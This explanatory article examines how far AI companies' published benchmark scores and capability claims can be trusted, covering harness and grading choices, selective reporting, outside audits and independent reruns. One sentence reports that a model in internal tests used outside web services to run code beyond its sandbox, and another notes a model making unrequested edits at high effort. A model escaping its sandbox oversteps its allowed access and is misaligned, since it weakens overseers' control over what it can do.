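# How reliable AI companies' research on their own models' capabilities is, and how to weigh independent findings against it

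## What AI companies claim about their models, and who checks

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the main source of evidence on what their own models can do. A model here means a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, work on a computer for hours at a time. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Before releasing one, a company tests it extensively. It then publishes some of the results, along with a few headline claims, which are its main statements about what the model can do. A headline claim can be a top score on a test, or a judgment that the model can (or can't yet) do the work of a researcher.

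Customers rely partly on these claims to choose products, investors to value companies, and governments to decide how much to worry. Yet the people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it. Outside organizations test many of the same models, mostly with less access, and sometimes get different results.

### From model to headline number

Most headline numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Its makers wanted questions that are hard even for specialists and hard to look up. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on it. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives the settings Anthropic used to get this score.

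A company may alter a benchmark's questions. Anthropic describes no changes to Humanity's Last Exam, but it altered other benchmarks in the same document. It dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a piece of software, because the original programs passed less than 90% of the hidden tests. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics benchmark called CritPt. Both changes look sensible, but the resulting scores shouldn't be compared with scores from the unaltered tests.

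The harness is the software that gives the model the questions, extracts its answers and scores them. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.6, as the grader. The choice of grader matters more on some tests than on others. For DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports, Anthropic cites the benchmark creators' finding that a different grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how systems rank. Humanity's Last Exam asks for short answers, which leave a grader much less room for judgment.

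When Anthropic ran the exam, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. The software that supplies such tools, and lets a model remember and take repeated steps, is called a scaffold or harness. Scaffolds can make a much larger difference than this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a software engineering benchmark to compare models in a basic scaffold with the best agents outsiders had built around them. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

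A model with web access could find the answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also restricted the page-opening tool after finding in internal tests that a model could use outside web services to run its own code beyond the sandbox. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs of copied answers, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong.

Testers also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolding, tools and computing budget. Here Anthropic set reasoning effort to the maximum and allowed up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question. More effort usually improves results, but on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it made small edits nobody had asked for, which the grader counts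 as failures. Anthropic reported the medium-effort score for Fable 5.1 and a higher-effort score for its predecessor, so each model appears at its own best setting. A customer who runs Fable 5.1 at maximum effort would get slightly worse results than the reported score suggests.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how they are combined. Anthropic ran the exam five times and averaged the results. A tester who counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded would get a higher score from the same model. Averaging removes much of the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the test. If the 2,500 questions are a random draw from all those that experts might have written, the standard error of a 65% score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 2,500), or about one percentage point. The standard error is larger on smaller tests. Anthropic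 ran each Claude model at least ten times on each of the 70 scientific computing tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and still reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

Finally, the company chooses which results to publish. The system card's summary table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. Anthropic's product page for the next model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives only the results with tools. This choice slightly affects how much progress readers see, since Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor by 1.2 points with tools and by 3.1 without them. The page also lists Fable 5.1 at 65.6%, while the model's own card lists 65.0%, a difference of about 15 questions. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference on the page, and it may come from a rerun under slightly different settings. Whatever the cause, it indicates how much a figure can vary within one company.

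Comparisons with rivals are even looser. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it generally takes other developers' figures from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's coding tool and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's. The table therefore compares combinations of model and coding tool, set up by people with different aims.

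### Four kinds of claim

A benchmark score is only one sort of headline claim, and the sorts differ most in who is able to check them.

Some results can be checked directly. In the launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says its new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formalized proof is written in a language that lets a computer verify each step, so anyone who has the file can check it without relying on the company's reputation. But checking the proof doesn't confirm that it took 30 hours or show how much people helped.

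Anyone with money and access to the same model can check a score on a public benchmark, such as the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2. But getting access to the same model can be harder than it seems. Anthropic sells one set of model weights under two names. Fable has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has looser ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, outside testers found that the earlier Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

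Broad claims about a model's capabilities rest on several tests and considerable judgment. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic concludes that the model is "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. No single experiment could confirm or refute that. The company bases its conclusion on internal tests, outside testing, a trend line of overall capability, and weaknesses its staff noticed. An outsider can rerun some of those tests, get the same results, and still disagree about what the evidence shows overall.

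Finally, some claims rest on data from inside the company. In the same card, Anthropic reports that it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. The evidence consists of things like staff surveys, internal experiments and records of who did what, and outsiders see it only by invitation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside team saw much of this material, but Anthropic then redacted most of what the team had found most informative.

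A single announcement often mixes claims that readers can test with claims they mostly have to take on trust. Readers can test the formalized proof in Anthropic's launch post, for example, but they have little way to check the same post's claim that the new models made possible software migrations that were "otherwise-infeasible" for its engineers.

### Where the claims appear

Launch posts are the most widely read and least detailed documents that AI companies publish about their models. They announce a product, give its price and highlight its strengths.

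A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and most of what outsiders know about the company's methods comes from such cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable several companies' cards are, but Simula did not test the models. Cards also change after publication, so anyone who cites one should probably note the date of the version. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures that had the wrong model name and changed the effort level at which it said Fable 5 did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

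A risk report is a company's periodic argument that the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic's covers all its models together and doesn't come out with every release. The August 2026 edition describes the company's models and actions as of July 15, and each system card since then explains whether the new model changes the overall assessment.

A company that sells shares to the US public has to publish securities filings for investors that describe its business and the risks to it, and it can be held legally liable if it misstates something important in them. That penalty is stronger than a misleading launch post usually brings, but the filings tend to contain far less about how tests were run.

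### Who checks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how capable and how dangerous advanced AI systems are. It tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure. For a risk assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary that went into Anthropic's system card.

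Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI and runs its own benchmark tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems it developed.

The company Artificial Analysis runs many models through the same tests and publishes a combined score for each, along with cost and speed. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 with a score of 65, at $26.54 and about 44 minutes per task. Headline claims often omit the cost and time.

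The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, founded in 2023, that focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. Its closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for the US government and works with companies on voluntary terms.

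University groups work on a smaller scale but can study questions that are hard to score. For instance, Princeton's CRUX project gives AI agents long tasks in realistic settings, and researchers examine what the agents did. Most of these checkers depend on the companies for at least some of their access.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who argue about whether company research is reliable often mean different things by "reliable". They may be asking whether a number is accurate, meaning that the company did what it describes and counted correctly. They may accept the number but ask whether it reflects how the model performs in other settings, on other tasks or for ordinary users. Or they may accept that the number is accurate and representative, but ask whether it supports the company's conclusion.

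In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also doubted that the survey was representative, since it was small, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument had a gap that no survey could fill, because AI might speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it.

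METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By the time of the review it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. Because a company can reach a correct conclusion without adequate evidence, counting how often companies turn out to be right isn't enough to judge the reliability of their research.

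Outside findings need the same scrutiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real hits among the 50 items a detector ranks as most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, reviewers confirmed that 21 of 50 suspect questions were bad, which may well be accurate but isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark of more than a thousand questions.

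## Four views on how far to trust company research

Published opinion on how far to trust AI companies' research falls roughly into four views. Some people think the research is broadly sound, and others think companies slant it. A third group accepts the scores but thinks the conclusions go too far, and a fourth thinks trust should depend on outside audits. Most of these people were writing about one report, one kind of test or one kind of risk rather than setting out a general theory, and several hold parts of more than one view.

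### The research is broadly sound

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued for believing insiders. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.) He was writing a few days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz thought the many readers who were surprised by this had little reason to be, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing, and people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops".

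According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's estimate was closer to METR's central figure than the outsiders' guesses were, but METR's range is wide. If AI explains just over half of the increase, the central figure implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5, well above Greenblatt's forecast. The bottom of the range implies a factor of only about 1.15, which Greenblatt had allowed for. METR worked largely from data Anthropic supplied, so its assessment is probably a better check on the company's reasoning than on the company's records.

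Insiders might know more for fairly simple reasons. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and guesses that they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. Mowshowitz thinks that including the unreleased models rules out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though the public models alone could support it. Companies are also well placed to get the best performance out of their own models, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests may understate that performance.

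Outsiders' methods can go out of date too. A METR trial found that AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that newer models seemed to speed developers up, and that the trial method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to make that work faster, so the raw data probably understated the speedup. Many had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. The first result may well have been right for the models it covered, but anyone who kept applying it to newer ones would have been too skeptical.

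Customers are another check on companies' claims. A business that buys a model to write software will probably find out within weeks whether the model does the job well enough, and can often switch to a rival if it doesn't. This gives a company that hopes for repeat business a reason not to exaggerate much. But the check works best for everyday usefulness. Few customers will notice a benchmark score that is three points too high, and none can try a model that the company keeps for internal use.

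### Companies slant the research

A company can publish only accurate numbers and still give a misleading picture, because it chooses the tests, the settings and the results to report. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with important exams such as the SAT, where exam boards keep the questions secret, watch the candidates, check their identities and hear appeals. AI developers face few such checks. They can train on test questions, submit as many attempts as they like and publish the favorable results. Wohnig and colleagues say that much of this is "often within current norms", so their argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest by the field's standards.

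The way people build a test can also favor some models over others, even if companies do nothing to cause it. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. Suppose two models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, and the questions one gets right are unrelated to those the other gets right. If the test keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second 50%. A new model will therefore look better than the models used for filtering even if it is no better.

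Filtering out easy questions accounts for some of the rise from the very low early scores on the exam, so it matters more for claims about progress than for claims about what a current model can do. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 61% of the remaining hard questions without tools, and removing the easy ones doesn't help it do that.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a remedy similar to a supervised exam. Models would answer unseen questions inside identical sealed environments, with signed logs of all inputs and outputs. After each round, the organizers would retire some questions and publish them for inspection. Keeping questions secret shifts trust from the company to whoever holds them, so the proposal spreads that job across a network of reviewers who check one another's work. Wohnig and colleagues want this to supplement open benchmarks, and they have built a prototype.

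Their paper is better at showing how companies could slant results than how much they do. It is a position paper that draws mostly on other people's findings, and some of its examples are allegations. But the choice of tests seems to affect even broad summaries of progress. Anthropic and Epoch AI each combine many benchmark scores into an index of overall capability, and the two indexes differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd couldn't get a clear explanation for the difference, but guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks while math has more influence on Epoch's. If so, neither index is wrong, but a reader who sees only one will get a partial view.

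Wording can also slant a result, sometimes by making a model look less capable. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but left out how close that guess was to two.

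### The scores are right but the conclusions go too far

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect rapid progress to continue, but they object to what people infer from tests of its abilities. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, which a computer can score automatically, such as making a program run faster. People often draw conclusions from these tests about open-ended tasks, where it takes an expert to judge the work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

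In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a researcher often can't tell right away whether an idea has worked. Research involves testing hunches, recognizing hopeless directions and going back to try something else, and a benchmark with a fixed answer doesn't require much of that. With colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, they tried to test agents directly on this kind of work by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected what the agents wrote. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two papers is a small sample and that they already had a well-known position in the debate.

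Earlier cases show the same kind of gap. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes running an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the automatic tests clearly measured only part of the job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay with the same name as the newsletter, gives a medical example. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the developer's own testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. It was much simpler than a frontier model, but it failed in the way this view predicts.

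The gap could matter a lot for forecasts because of a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a new model a hundred times faster and can't help with the other half. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/100, or 0.505, of its former time, so progress is only about twice as fast. If AI could speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, progress would be about nine times faster. So two people who agree on every benchmark score can still make very different forecasts of AI progress if they disagree about how much of AI research is open-ended.

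AI as Normal Technology concedes that some AI progress, such as making existing systems cheaper and faster, needs only verifiable work. Companies already use agents productively for this. The newsletter's writers doubt that it can lead to explosive progress but treat the question as open. Mowshowitz is less doubtful, and reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public can't see much of the evidence on the point where these two views disagree most.

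A company's conclusions can also go beyond its data by understating a model's effect. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos, and argued that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both claims. Its author doubts the fourfold figure, but also guesses that if "productive" means people do their work that many times faster, about a fivefold gain would be enough to double progress. On that reading, a fourfold gain would be close to the threshold that Anthropic said was far away.

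In *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Using one name for protein-structure predictors, chess programs and chatbots is partly marketing, Bender says, because it suggests that a single technology does all of these things. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what "AI" has achieved, but a weaker reason to distrust claims about one named model, since testers can try the same model on math, programming and physics.

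### Trust should depend on outside audits

The fourth view concerns who should judge company research more than how good it is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can't judge it from published documents, even honest ones, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that the public shouldn't simply accept companies "checking their own homework", which has a poor track record in other industries. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to do the same with independent experts, who would examine private evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

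They also want auditors to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, using a scale of four levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. So even people who want audits don't think current ones can prove that a company is telling the truth.

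Brundage and colleagues mainly discuss claims about safety and security, and say little about benchmark tables. But safety claims overlap with capability claims. Companies' risk reports, for example, assess whether a model can automate research. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's reviewers, who had seen the private version of the report and other internal data, thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have struggled to reach that view with any confidence.

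Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because those claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was giving personal views. Cotra argues that investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. If auditors publish only a verdict, the public can't check their judgment any more than it can check the companies'. With the evidence published, readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgment calls and tell a good investigator from an overly friendly one.

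METR's current approach, set out in October 2026, is a compromise between confidentiality and openness. METR can tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access to models and tokens to run them.

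Anthropic, which would itself be audited, has partly accepted the argument for audits. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, since some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues' reasoning is essentially the same.

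### Where the views are compatible

The same announcement can support several of these views at once. Google said that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan investigated the claim and, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #170*, found that it was mostly press-release puffery with a grain of truth. Yet their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that it "would be a mistake" to dismiss all such experiments because companies run them. It says Google's experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

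The first and third views conflict less than they seem. Brinsa reports that METR found progress had doubled on well-specified tasks. Insiders could be right about those tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues could also be right that open-ended work lags behind.

People who hold the other views often want audits too. Bommasani is an author of both *The missing quadrant* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the latter says that being an author doesn't imply agreeing with all of it. Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have listened sooner to what insiders said about the pace of progress, also wants Congress to see METR's unredacted report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but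 said they didn't meet the pledge.

### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements depend largely on five factual questions.

1. Do company results reproduce? If outsiders test the same model with similar settings and get similar scores, as Epoch AI has tried to do, then companies are at least counting correctly. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the two sides may have set up the test differently.

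2. Are the tests and the reporting selective? Reruns can't answer this. A score that a company picked because it was flattering will reproduce as well as any other, and so may one that a model earned by memorizing leaked answers. To find slant of this kind, outsiders have to look at the results a company left out, or try the model on questions it can't have seen.

3. Which way do incentives push? It is natural to assume that companies exaggerate, because impressive models attract customers and investors. But a company may also want to play down a capability that would trigger its own safety rules or worry a government. If the direction varies, readers can't correct for bias by marking every claim down.

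4. Do the scores support the broad claims? This is the main dispute between Mowshowitz and Kapoor and colleagues. It depends on how well success at verifiable tasks predicts success at open-ended ones, and on how much of AI research is open-ended.

5. Are the checkers themselves reliable? The case for audits depends on this, and METR is frank about its own limits. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the group says that its need for good relations with companies affected some judgment calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions. Olle Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and similar organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development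 and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. An auditor can have full access and complete independence and still lack a test hard enough to measure the model.

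## Do outside checks reproduce what companies publish?

When outsiders have rerun a company's tests under similar conditions, they have usually got similar results. But they have checked only a small share of the results companies publish. Independent scores are especially scarce for tests of agents, where differences in setup affect scores most.

### Results that anyone can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formalized proofs. Nobody could read that much closely, so other mathematicians checked it by machine.

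The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Part of the work was to check that the theorem proved was the Riemann Hypothesis, since someone could prove an easier theorem and give it the same name. Alpöge and Claude didn't write the statement of the hypothesis themselves, because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathematicians had added it in an earlier project, which they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

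Dozens of people compiled the Lean files and got the same output. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. A bug that lets a false proof through one checker is unlikely to be in all of them. Sutherland, at MIT, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is adding an unproved assumption. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, got the same result and published the scripts so anyone can repeat the check (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

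Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The verdicts on the proof came from the checking programs, which give the same answer no matter who starts them. Having Claude judge the proof would have been a serious weakness.

All this establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude did, and the Lean and Mathlib communities don't mention Claude in their certification. Readers have to rely on Alpöge's own account of Claude's role, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work toward a similar setting for the real problem. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The account's timeline starts with a mathematical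 result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. So an expert in the field chose the direction, and the work may have drawn on a rival company's recent findings. Claude's contribution is still extraordinary for a model, but it's different from proving the hypothesis simply on request.

A valid proof also doesn't show how much it cost to produce or what other attempts failed. If Anthropic had tried Claude on fifty famous problems and Claude had solved only this one, the proof would be just as correct but weaker evidence of what Claude can usually do. People can also be certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers, and the 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

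Anthropic's other recent example is a historical puzzle about ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. The curves in it depend on numbers called seeds, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. The best-known story was that an NSA employee had generated them from a joke sentence that he later forgot. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic reported that the seeds came from timestamps. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke-sentence theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes.

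The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. To verify the claim, he wrote a separate program that follows the recipe (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). The program starts an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tries each batch of 20 bytes as a seed until one gives a valid curve. With the clock set to 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

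A match like this can't be luck. A seed is 160 bits long, so it has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and the published seeds all turn up within the first 2¹³ or so batches, which gives about 2³⁹ seeds to try. The chance that any of them would match a particular published seed by accident is about 2³⁹/2¹⁶⁰, or 1 in 2¹²¹. The recipe is easy to check, even though it was hard to find, so the finding is trustworthy whatever one thinks of Anthropic.

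But Valsorda's program can't confirm the 30-minute figure or show whether there were earlier attempts. Ten people from Anthropic claimed the bounty. One of them, Steve Weis, had written an article on the origins of the seeds, so the company had considerable expertise available. The recipe also produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda hasn't found a good explanation for this.

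### Novelty and secrecy

A model's result can be correct even when the company's claim about it is wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom had listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know about the papers. Weil deleted the post.

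Checking the solutions in Lean wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the solutions were correct. The false claim was that the problems were previously unsolved, and it took someone who knew the field to notice. This mistake is more likely with obscure problems, which few people follow, than with the Riemann hypothesis, because every mathematician would have heard if that had been solved. Finding forgotten papers is also a useful ability, but Weil was announcing that the model could solve open problems.

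The public has even less to go on when companies keep the evidence secret. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods. They have a good reason, since the details could help attackers before everyone has moved to safer systems.

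There is some outside confirmation. Two days before the statement, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. But the NSA had warned the day before about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, and the companies have since said that the US government was referring to their discoveries, so Whitehouse was very probably talking about the same work.

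The British agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and no obvious reason to flatter two American companies. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it isn't clear whether British staff reproduced the work or relied on American analysis. Whitehouse also didn't say how much he thought the AI models had contributed. The confirmation is good reason to believe that the weaknesses are real, but it's much weaker evidence than Valsorda's check, which any programmer can repeat. It also adds almost nothing to what the companies say about their models.

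### Rerunning a set of questions

Nothing published with a benchmark score proves it, so an outsider who wants to check one has to test the model again. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best-performing model it had already tested on GPQA and compared the published score with its own. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

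| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error of the rerun (points) | Published minus rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
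| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was exactly one standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so its figure in the table comes from another outside tester whose results the company had endorsed. Excluding Mistral leaves seven comparisons, and the company's score is higher than the outside score in six of them. The average gap is 1.1 points. If each side were equally likely to score higher, companies would lead in six or more of the seven about 6% of the time. This weakly suggests that companies' scores tend to be slightly higher. Even if they do, the cause needn't be exaggeration, since companies may know better how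 to run their own models.

The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but it's less informative about small ones. A difference between a published score and the rerun counted as significant only if it was at least about two standard errors, which is four to six points depending on the model. A company could therefore have added three points to its score without creating a significant difference.

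### How much of a gap is chance

On a test this small, even an honestly reported score is imprecise. For a model that answers 77% of 198 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 6 points, each way, so a score of 77% is compatible with a model that would get anywhere from 71% to 83% on a very large set of similar questions. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point would take about 6,800 questions.

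This calculation is right for someone who wants to know how well the model handles science questions in general, but it allows too wide a margin of error for someone checking a company's published score. The company and the outsider used the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects them equally and mostly cancels out. That leaves the variation between runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

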